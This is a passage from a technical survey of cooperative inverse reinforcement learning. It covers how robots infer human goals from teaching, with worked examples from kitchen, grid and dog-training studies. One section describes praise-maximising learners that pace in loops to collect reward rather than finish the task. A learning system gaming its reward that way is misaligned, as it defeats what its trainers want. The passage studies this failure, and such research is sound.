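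Making one of each leads to a total reward of 51, making two paperclips to 92θ, and making two staples to 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. This is also her part of the best joint solution, in which the robot expects her to choose this way, but she gains from this choice even if the robot still expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption.

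"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward. Across 500 random settings of θ, with 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations did better than the expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later lost through its errors (F > 962, p < 0.0001). The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of demonstrations.

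The robot's loss was smallest when it expected the demonstrator to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing from her path if it expected her to act randomly. If it expected her to act perfectly, many different values of θ predicted the same path, so she could not show which one was hers.

### A choice rule that includes the robot's belief

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solve the game for a robot that expects the person to teach. They call the person pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, a term from linguistics for listeners who consider why a speaker chose her words.

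They keep the Boltzmann choice model but change the value in the exponent. Let b be the robot's current belief, which gives a probability to each candidate θ. In each round the robot takes an action r, and the person sees it before choosing her own action a. Her choice follows

P(a | θ, b, r) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a, r; θ))

and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the same formula as its likelihood:

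new b(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b, r) × b(θ)

Q is the total reward the pair can expect from state s onwards if θ is true. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next round, in which the robot acts on its new belief. An action by the person that achieves nothing by itself can have a high Q because of what the robot will do after seeing it. The robot chooses its own action to maximise expected Q, averaging over the values of θ it considers possible and the person's likely responses.

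These definitions are circular. The robot interprets her action using P, which depends on Q, which depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on how it interprets her action. The solution is a fixed point, a set of probabilities under which she has reason to act as the robot expects. The regress of beliefs about beliefs stops there, because another round of reasoning would produce the same probabilities.

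### One step with two dishes

The test domain, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot make either soup or salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. They earn a reward only for making the dish the person wants, and she can't tell the robot directly which one it is.

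Suppose the tomatoes are chopped and the bread is toasted. The person has one move left, and then the robot has one. She wants soup, but the robot believes there is a 70 per cent chance she wants salad and a 30 per cent chance she wants soup. She can chop spinach, which would ruin a soup, or wait. The right dish is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 5.

A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the dish. If she wanted salad, she could chop the spinach or leave it to the robot, so she would wait half the time. If she wanted soup, she would wait with probability exp(5)/[exp(5) + exp(0)], or 99.3 per cent. When she waits, the robot calculates

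soup: 0.3 × 0.993 = 0.298
salad: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.350

After rescaling, soup has a probability of 46 per cent. The robot adds spinach and ruins the soup.

A pragmatic robot allows for the fact that she knows it is unsure. Suppose it would respond to a wait by puréeing the tomatoes. Someone who wanted salad would then lose her dish by waiting, so she would wait with a probability of only 0.7 per cent. The calculation becomes

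soup: 0.3 × 0.993 = 0.298
salad: 0.7 × 0.007 = 0.005

Soup now has a probability of 98 per cent, and the robot purées the tomatoes. The calculation assumed this response, so this is a fixed point. In Fisac and colleagues' own two-dish example, the person also waits instead of adding spinach. She makes the same moves with both robots, but only the pragmatic one cooks the soup.

The small example has a second fixed point. Suppose the robot would respond to a wait by adding spinach. Whatever the person did, she would fail if she wanted soup and succeed if she wanted salad, so in either case she would wait half the time. The wait would then carry no information, so the robot would stay 70 per cent confident that she wanted salad and would add spinach. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that solutions may not be unique. They imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or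 a red object. The reverse pairing would work just as well if both players expected it, so the equations don't determine which pairing they use, though people tend to settle on the obvious one.

With four recipes and a robot that started with no idea which one the person wanted, the pairs cooked the right dish with these probabilities:

| Simulated person | Expert person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
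|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people behaved exactly as their robots assumed, so these figures show what the solution can achieve if the model of the person is right. The person and the robot also both differ between the two columns.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, paired four kinds of simulated person with four kinds of robot in a similar cooking game, which separated the effect of the person teaching from the effect of the robot expecting it. Averaged over the robots, pairs with a rational person succeeded 94 per cent of the time when she taught and 70 per cent when she acted as an expert. With a noisy person, the figures were 91 and 41 per cent. A rational teacher succeeded every time,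 even with a robot that expected a rational expert. In that game, success depended much more on whether the person taught than on whether the robot expected it. Whether real people teach this way has to be tested by experiment.

### The cost of planning over beliefs

The value of an action depends on what the robot will learn from it, so the robot has to plan over its possible beliefs as well as over states of the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two-player game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which a single agent can't see part of the state. The robot's belief then summarizes everything it needs from the past.

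The reduction makes the game much easier than a general problem with two separately informed agents, but it creates a very large number of options. Each option pairs a robot action with a rule that gives the person's action for every possible θ. There are |A_H| to the power |Θ| such rules. If the person has four actions, there are 256 rules for four recipes and over a million for ten.

Malik and colleagues removed this factor. A plan already specifies how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. Since she knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action for each θ and ignore every other rule. They proved that this still finds the optimal solution, and the method also works if she follows a Boltzmann rule. With two ingredients and two recipes, it cut planning time from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes, it cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11, a factor of about 3,500.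 The older method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds.

The space of beliefs still gains a dimension with every extra candidate. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still consider planning over it too slow during an interaction, but they found a class of games that don't require this planning. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. The next block must go on the side for the first shape but can go on the side or on top for the second. If the robot gives the first shape a probability b and then sees a side placement, a literal reading can raise that probability to 2b/(1 + b) at most, however rational the person is. The kitchen example has the same structure, and the formula gives its 46 per cent when b is 0.3. If b is below one third, the literal robot builds the second shape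 whatever the person does.

Their method starts with the literal robot, makes its responses slightly random, and works out how a person should act towards it. A pragmatic robot then interprets her actions on the assumption that she acts this way. If each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, this single round of reasoning solves the game. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to each player. In the kitchen example, the method also selects the useful fixed point. If the person waits, a slightly random robot might purée the tomatoes, and that possibility is enough to make someone who wants salad chop the spinach herself.

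Larger systems usually fix a model of the person in advance. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm plans with those predictions. With a simulated builder, the assistant completed 26 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

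The simulated builder was partly based on recordings of people working with a helper, so she may teach to some extent. But she doesn't change her behaviour when the assistant learns to interpret her differently, so this setup doesn't involve the circular reasoning in Fisac and colleagues' solution. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the user's behaviour fixed when it adapts the game to assistants based on language models.

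The players can also develop a convention through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient learning rules for both players when the person's preference can change from round to round. In the long run the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This guarantee requires the person to follow her learning rule. The paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

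### What the person has to know about the robot

The belief b appears in the person's choice rule, so she has to know the probability the robot assigns to each θ. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that she can't observe these probabilities, but assume she can calculate them or infer them from the robot's behaviour. They treat her mistakes as part of the random noise that β describes.

Noise is a poor model of a consistent misunderstanding. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants salad and thinks the robot is 99.9 per cent sure of it. Waiting would not change the belief of a robot that certain, so she can reasonably wait and leave the spinach to it. But the robot is only 70 per cent sure, so it takes her wait as a deliberate signal for soup and purées the tomatoes, whereas a literal robot would have made the salad.

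She also has to know the convention. In one of Malik and colleagues' solutions, a person who wants tomato soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich waits. In the other kitchen, waiting means soup, so a newcomer would have trouble guessing which convention applies.

### Letting the person estimate the robot's belief

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, give the simulated person her own estimate of the robot's belief. Her choice rule keeps its form, but this estimate, written b̂ here, replaces b:

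P(a | θ, b̂, r) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b̂, a, r; θ))

She estimates the robot's belief with a particle filter in which each particle is a complete belief the robot might hold. After each round, the filter updates every particle as the robot would update its belief. It then reweights the particles by how well they explain the robot's latest action, and resamples. If the robot purées the tomatoes, for example, particles that give salad a high probability lose weight.

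The robot doesn't use b̂ because it can't observe the person's estimate. Li and colleagues instead use the robot's actual belief b in both its planning and its Bayesian update, arguing that b̂ and b will eventually agree. The robot therefore interprets her actions just as in Fisac and colleagues' solution, and would still misread a wait by someone who overestimated its certainty. The method makes the way the simulated person follows the robot more realistic, but the robot still can't allow for her mistakes.

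Li and colleagues tested the new method with simulated people in ChefWorld and in GridWorld, where the two players collect features that the person values at +1 or −1. They set β to 1, used 100 particles and averaged 10 runs of each experiment. They compared the method with two versions of Malik and colleagues' planner, one for rational people and one for noisy people, and with a multi-agent form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ChefWorld, the new method assigned the highest probability to the true θ by the end. It also earned the most reward in the two largest kitchens, which had eight recipes with five ingredients and ten recipes with six. In GridWorld, its estimates were closest to the true values.

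These comparisons are plotted averages without significance tests, and the simulated person did not behave the same way with every method. If a method calculated joint values for the two players, she used them to choose her actions. Otherwise she used her own values and ignored the robot's actions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a more cooperative person.

A further ChefWorld experiment started with a mismatch between the robot's belief and the person's estimate of it, and varied β. The two converged after about 80 steps at β = 10, 140 at β = 5 and 260 at β = 1, which would be many meals for a real cook. At β = 0.5 the person acted so randomly that the two never converged. The main comparisons used β = 1 and ran for only 200 steps, so if they began with a similar mismatch, it may have lasted to the end.

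Even when the person estimated the robot's belief accurately, the robot did not necessarily learn what she wanted. Her estimate was most accurate at β = 10, but the robot ended up less confident of the true θ than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people produce fewer instructive actions. That would fit the navigation experiment, where a robot that expected the person to act perfectly couldn't tell many values of θ apart. But in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, the success rate kept rising with β until it reached 100 per cent, so the drop in confidence may instead come from the approximations in the new method.

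## Whether people really teach, and what a wrong assumption costs

The people in those cooking games were simulations programmed to teach. To test whether real people teach, an experimenter can give two groups the same task and tell only one group that somebody will learn from watching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two such experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

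### Showing a task and doing it

Their model of teaching has three steps. Someone who is only doing a task follows the Boltzmann choice model. An observer who assumes this sees her path j and uses Bayes' rule to infer her reward function R. Someone who is showing the task then favours the paths that would lead that observer to the right answer:

P(show j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

At α = 0 she picks a path at random, and as α grows she settles on the most informative one.

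In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Often two routes were equally short, but one left the goal ambiguous for longer. For two of the goals, people in the show group arrived by the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times in three rounds, compared with 1.05 in the do group (p < 0.001).

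In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the do group took efficient routes to the goal, while those in the show group wandered over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. On average, the show group returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the do group (p < 0.01). The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. People may teach less when detours are penalised.

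Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It estimated the rewards more accurately from the show group's paths. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching even when its algorithm assumes that no one is teaching, as in the simulated navigation task of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

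### Praise that a robot can collect

People also teach with praise and scolding. A learner can treat praise as a reward to maximize or as evidence of what the teacher wants. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which kind of learner people's feedback suits.

Their participants trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, four steps in all, without entering the garden. Participants could give it a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing, praise (0.5) or treats (1).

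Suppose the dog is next to the house. Going in earns treats worth 1 and ends the day. Stepping back earns nothing, but stepping forward again earns praise worth 0.5. If the dog discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, pacing back and forth forever is worth about 2.4, so a dog that wants to maximise praise never goes in. The teacher could break this positive reward cycle by scolding every step back, or by saving her rewards for the moment the dog enters the house.

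Most people left such cycles in place. In the first study, 39 participants judged single moves by 24 different dogs, which covered every possible move. They also said which sequences of feedback they thought a dog would enjoy. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. One loop that went most of the way along the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start earned an average of 1.20 per lap.

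A learner that treats praise as evidence can also misread it. In a cluster analysis, 15 participants praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. A robot that took each "good dog" to mean "that was the best move" would draw the wrong conclusion from the second group's praise. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

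In two further studies, the dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever feedback it got. After two perfect days, 37 participants still gave the garden loop 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days, 41 participants gave it 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its true ability, with an average correlation of more than 0.9. They also praised the same correct steps less as it improved. A robot that took praise literally might conclude that those steps had become less valuable, whereas one that modelled what the teacher believed about it could infer that she thought it had learned them.

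Finally, the researchers ran three experiments with 180 people each, using algorithms that actually learned from the feedback. The learner appeared as a dog in two of them and as a small boy in the third. In all three, people taught the whole task more successfully to learners that treated praise as evidence than to learners that maximised it (p < 0.001). The learners that maximised praise mostly stayed on the path but often failed to finish, and their trainers didn't respond by cutting the praise for intermediate steps. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were harder for people to train.

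*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason to treat praise as evidence. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may keep writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. If praise were only a reward to him, he would have no reason to continue once it ended. The robots in the earlier sections also treat approval as evidence. They are safe from praise loops because they use approval to estimate θ and gain nothing from approval itself, but they still need a correct account of why the person approved.

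### Four pairings of person and robot

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A literal person does what is best for the task, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. Fisac and colleagues call this last kind of robot pragmatic.

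In their example, a robot has to infer whether it may walk on some grass. If the grass is off limits, everyone stays on the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the grass is off limits, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises that probability to 67 per cent. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, raises it to 100 per cent, because she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

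To compare the pairings, suppose the robot's loss is the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer. The average losses are then:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the same ranking holds in every common-payoff game, meaning any game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff. With U for that payoff and the person listed first,

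U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
2. The pedagogic person has adapted to a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

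The second step allows the person to be irrational to any degree, as long as her teaching does no worse with a literal robot than not teaching at all.

A robot that expects teaching from a literal person therefore does worse than one that takes a teacher literally. But those two cases involve different people as well as different robots, and a designer can choose only the robot. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot, which expects teaching, does 0.06 better than the literal robot if the person teaches and 0.08 worse if she doesn't, so it does better on average when more than 60 per cent of people teach. The theorem guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case, but which robot is better on average depends on the task and on how many people teach.

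### The same robots with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths from "Showing versus Doing". Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions the person had. With simulated people, the pedagogic robot did best when the person taught, as the theorem requires. With real people, the literal robot was more accurate for the do group. It was also slightly more accurate for the show group, whom the experimenters had asked to teach, but that difference was not significant.

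Bad tuning is unlikely to be the reason, because the model's settings came from earlier work that had fitted them to human demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the show group weren't teaching. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When they simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90 per cent, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

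An obvious remedy is to let the robot allow for people who teach only part of the time. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic choices predicted the show group's behaviour far better than either pure model, yet the robot that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, in which people have one of two goals and make one of three gestures:

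| | Gesture 1 | Gesture 2 | Gesture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In nine observations, people with goal 1 make gesture 1 twice and gesture 2 once, while people with goal 2 make gesture 2 twice and gesture 3 four times. Model A fits these frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as model B does. But the robot needs to infer goals, and only gesture 2 leaves any doubt about them. On seeing it, a robot with model A gives each goal a probability of one half, while a robot with model B gives two thirds to goal 2, which is right two times out of three. Over all nine cases, the probability of inferring every goal correctly is 0.125 with A and 0.148 with B. (The paper gives a lower figure for B because of a slip in an exponent, but its conclusion holds.)

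Model B does better only because its error cancels another one. The robot assumes that both goals are equally common, but goal 2 is twice as common in the data. With the correct prior, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. Better prediction can therefore make inference worse if the robot's model has another error, as it usually does with real people.

### Learning which kind of person it is

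A robot doesn't have to commit itself in advance. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief over the value parameters θ and the person's teaching strategy φ. After seeing her take action u in state x, the robot updates both:

new b(θ, φ) ∝ P(u | x, θ, φ) × b(θ, φ)

Adding up the probabilities over all strategies gives its belief about θ alone.

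In their example, a robot sorts screws into short and long after a person points to one that counts as short. She may pick a short screw at random, or she may teach by picking one close to the dividing line. Suppose there are ten screws, with lengths from 1 to 10, and a teacher always points to the longest short one. The robot starts by treating the two strategies as equally likely, and the ten possible dividing lines as equally likely. After the person points to screw 6, the probability that she is teaching rises to 61 per cent, and the probability that 6 is the longest short screw rises to 71 per cent. If she points to 6 again, the probability that she is teaching rises to 92 per cent. If she points to 3 the second time instead, she can't be teaching, and the probability that 6 is the longest short screw falls to 32 per cent.

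Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users of a noisier version. The robot with the joint belief made fewer sorting errors than robots that always assumed one strategy or the other. Even when 90 per cent of users were teachers and the robot initially gave teaching a 50 per cent probability, it eventually did better than a robot that always assumed teaching.

Losey and O'Malley also simulated 900 people who demonstrated routes across grids of 64 squares. Each person had a strategy between −1 and +1, where negative values meant a bias towards low-reward squares and positive values a bias towards high-reward ones. In all nine combinations of noise level and number of features, the robot with the joint belief lost less reward than robots that assumed −1 or +1 (p < 0.05). But the experiment didn't include a robot that assumed 0, the ordinary literal assumption, so it doesn't show that inferring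 people's strategies is better than taking them literally.

The method also needs a list of strategies that includes something close to what people do. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) identifies five strategies in data on people teaching robots. Some teachers correct the robot, with anything from a brief nudge to a full explanation, while others adapt the task or deliberately leave the robot alone. Losey and O'Malley also assume that a person's strategy stays the same and does not depend on what the robot does. The dog trainers, who praised less as the dog improved, would violate that assumption. Losey and O'Malley suggest handling such changes by making the robot gradually forget old evidence.

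### What newer work changes

Much of the recent work on wrong models of the person deals with β, the coefficient for how reliably she chooses. Designers usually have to set it themselves, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong value can bias what the robot learns or obscure it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that small errors do little damage in one class of models. In these models, β only multiplies the weights θ, so a wrong value rescales them but keeps their proportions, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deliberately varies β so that answers probably distorted by a cognitive bias count for less.

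Teaching changes which options a person favours, not just how reliably she picks them, so mistaking it for ordinary behaviour is a different kind of error from misjudging her reliability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, meaning that the person doesn't follow the assumed decision model at all. Its method still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not match hers. Methods that model human error have mostly assumed that the person's behaviour stays fixed over time, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

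In a direct reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In their block-building game, suppose 20 per cent of people want the first shape and the robot knows this. A literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not people teach. A pragmatic robot is right every time with people who teach but only 60 per cent of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the second shape happen to place their block on the side, which the robot takes as a signal for the first.

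On average, the pragmatic robot gains as much from teachers as it loses with literal people. But someone who wants the second shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to place her block on top, whereas someone who wants the first shape can't get it from the literal robot whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test this with human participants, so it doesn't overturn Milli and Dragan's result. Taking people literally remains the safer default for a robot whose users are new to it. The case for expecting them to teach is stronger when they have time to learn how the robot interprets them.

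## A gradient learner that asks why the teacher chose an example

Most of the robots in the last two sections that expected to be taught worked through a short list of possible values of θ, such as four recipes or eight reward functions for coloured tiles. A robot with dozens of continuous weights has too many possible values to list. The teacher-aware learner that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021 instead keeps a single estimate of θ and improves it by gradient steps, with one extra term to account for the teaching.

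In each round, the teacher receives a small batch of random examples and shows the learner the one she expects to bring its estimate closest to the true weights, assuming it takes an ordinary gradient step. The learner has a model of how she chooses, so it can also infer which true weights would have made this example look better to her than the others.

### Teaching volume

Suppose a teacher shows the scouts routes together with their true values, and only time and resources matter. The true weights on time and resources are (0.9, 0.4), which needn't sum to 1 here, and the scouts' estimate is (0.5, 0.5). The batch has two routes. Route T scores 1 on time and 0 on resources, so its true value is 0.9. Route R scores 0 on time and 1 on resources, so its true value is 0.4. The scouts predict 0.5 for both.

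A learner that predicts numbers usually tries to reduce its loss, here half the squared error. Write L for the loss on an example x and g for the direction in which that loss falls fastest:

L(x, θ) = ½ [true value − θ·f(x)]²
g(x, θ) = [true value − θ·f(x)] f(x)

The gradient is (0.4, 0) for route T and (0, −0.1) for route R. With a learning rate α of 0.5, route T would move the estimate to (0.7, 0.5) and route R would move it to (0.5, 0.45). The squared distance to the true weights starts at 0.17. Route T would cut it by 0.12 and route R by only 0.0075, so the teacher shows route T.

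This reduction in squared distance is the teaching volume of an example. If d is the vector from the current estimate to the true weights,

TV(x) = 2α d·g(x, θ) − α² |g(x, θ)|²

The teaching volume is positive exactly when Losey's condition for a helpful step holds. Yuan and colleagues took the idea from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017). *Iterative Machine Teaching* studied the same kind of teacher with a learner that does not reason about her. Liu and colleagues call d·g the usefulness of an example and |g|² its difficulty, because a learner gets a large gradient from an example it is badly wrong about. Gradients tend to be large at first and small near the target, so difficulty matters more early on. A teacher who follows the formula therefore tends to start with easy examples and move to hard ones. She looks only one step ahead, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge isn't the best long-run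 plan even for a teacher who knows everything about the learner.

To calculate d, the teacher would need to see the learner's weights. She may not even use the same features to describe an example, as when a person teaches a robot. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the learner report its predicted value for every example in the batch before she chooses. She can then work out an approximate teaching volume:

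TV′(x, θ*) = 2α [L(x, θ) − L(x, θ*)] − α² |g(x, θ)|²

θ* is the true weights. The drop in loss replaces d·g. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), this drop is never larger than d·g, so the approximation never overstates the learner's progress. In the example, the approximation gives 0.04 for route T and 0.0025 for route R, and the teacher's choice stays the same.

### The extra term

The learner models her choice with the Boltzmann formula, using the approximate teaching volume where earlier robots used the value of a route. If the true weights were θ′, she would choose example x from the batch with probability

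P(x | θ′) = exp(β TV′(x, θ′)) / Σ exp(β TV′(x′, θ′))

where the sum runs over every example x′ in the batch. The coefficient β now measures how reliably she picks the most helpful example.

The learner wants weights that make two things probable: the value she attached to the example, and her choice of that example. The ordinary gradient step deals with the value. For the choice, the learner takes the logarithm of the formula:

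log P(chosen | θ′) = β TV′(chosen, θ′) − log Σ exp(β TV′(x′, θ′))

It then needs the derivative with respect to θ′. The candidate θ′ enters TV′ only through the term −2α L(x, θ′). Since g is the direction in which L falls, the derivative of TV′ is 2α g(x, θ′). The first part of the logarithm therefore contributes 2αβ times the gradient of the chosen example. The second part contributes 2αβ times the average gradient of the batch, with each example counted according to its probability under the model. Subtracting one from the other gives

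2αβ [g(chosen, θ′) − average g(x, θ′)]

This has the same form as the gradient for route choices, which was the observed features minus the expected ones. Here the learner compares the lesson it received with the lesson it expected.

Multiplying by the learning rate turns this into a step. The complete update has two parts:

θ̂ = θ + α g(chosen, θ)
new θ = θ̂ + 2α²β [g(chosen, θ̂) − average g(x, θ̂)]

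The first line is the update a naive learner would make. The second line needs the target θ′, which the learner doesn't know. If it used its current estimate, the drop in loss would be zero for every example, and only the difficulty term would remain. The learner would then expect the teacher to choose the easiest example, here route R, whatever she was trying to teach. The naive step gives a better guess, θ̂ = (0.7, 0.5). With that guess, the approximate teaching volume is 0.02 for route T and −0.0025 for route R, so route T, the one she chose, now scores higher.

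With β at 2, the model gives route T a probability of 51 per cent. The gradients at θ̂ are (0.2, 0) for route T and (0, −0.1) for route R, so their average is about (0.10, −0.05). The chosen gradient minus this average is (0.10, 0.05), and 2α²β is 1, so the estimate moves from (0.7, 0.5) to about (0.80, 0.55). The weight on time is now much closer to its true value of 0.9, but the weight on resources has moved further from its true value of 0.4. This is because the extra term pushes the estimate away from what the unchosen example would have taught, assuming that the teacher would have shown that example if its lesson had mattered more. The estimate still improves overall, as its distance from the true weights falls from 0.224 after the naive step to 0.181.

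If β is 0, the learner assumes that the teacher picks at random, so her choice carries no information about the target. The extra term is multiplied by zero, which leaves the ordinary gradient step.

### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove that a single update by the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as a naive one, under these conditions:

- The example the teacher chose also has the highest approximate teaching volume in the learner's own model, once the learner has taken its naive step.
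- From that new position, the chosen example's gradient points further towards the true weights than the runner-up's does.
- No gradient in the batch exceeds some fixed size.
- β is large enough.

The learner cannot check the second condition without knowing the true weights. The last condition is odd because a large β makes the extra step short. As β grows, the model becomes almost certain that the teacher would choose the example she did, so the average gradient approaches the chosen gradient. The difference between them shrinks much faster than β grows. The proof relies on this because an extra step that is short enough and points roughly the right way can't overshoot.

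The two-route example meets the first three conditions, and it shows how much depends on β:

| β | Model's probability for route T | New estimate | Distance from true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (0.70, 0.50) | 0.224 |
| 2 | 51% | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.181 |
| 20 | 61% | (1.48, 0.89) | 0.758 |
| 400 | 99.99% | (0.70, 0.50) | 0.220 |

At β = 400 the theorem's guarantee holds, but the gain over the naive learner is tiny. At β = 20 the learner overshoots and ends up further from the truth than before the lesson, when the distance was 0.412. The theorem guarantees only that some sufficiently large β does no harm. It doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size or cover the moderate values of β at which the extra term has a large effect. It also assumes that the teacher follows the formula exactly.

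A second result covers the whole course of learning. It requires batches that closely represent the full set of examples, a loss that changes smoothly from one example to another, and a property that Liu and colleagues call teaching monotonicity. This property means that if one learner starts closer to the truth than another, it is still at least as close after each receives its best next lesson. They proved that squared error has this property when the examples' feature vectors have a limited length. If the conditions for each single step also hold, the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the naive one, up to a small error. This result, too, shows only that the teacher-aware learner does no worse, so the evidence that it learns faster comes from experiments.

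### Learning from a computer teacher

The first experiments used a program as the teacher. The tasks included linear regression, classifying images, simplifying equations and inverse reinforcement learning. In the image tasks, the teacher taught only the last layer of a neural network, which takes weighted sums of features that the earlier layers extract. The teacher and the learner often had different features. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, their features came from networks with different numbers of layers.

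Yuan and colleagues compared the teacher-aware learner with three others, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. Every batch held 20 examples, and every learner had a learning rate of 0.001. The first of the three averaged the gradient over the whole batch and the second used one random example from it. These two performed almost identically. The third had the same helpful teacher as the teacher-aware learner but took her examples at face value, and it did noticeably better than the first two, though by a limited amount. The teacher-aware learner did better than all three and converged within 2,000 rounds, by which time the naive learner had made only limited progress on most tasks.

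In the inverse reinforcement learning task, the learner had to estimate 64 weights, one for the reward of each square on an 8×8 map. Each reward was a random number between −2 and 2. An example was a square and a direction to move from it, and each batch contained 20 random examples. Many of the moves the teacher passed over would therefore have been bad, so a learner could benefit simply from pushing its estimate away from them. The teacher-aware learner also did better on maps where only three squares had any reward.

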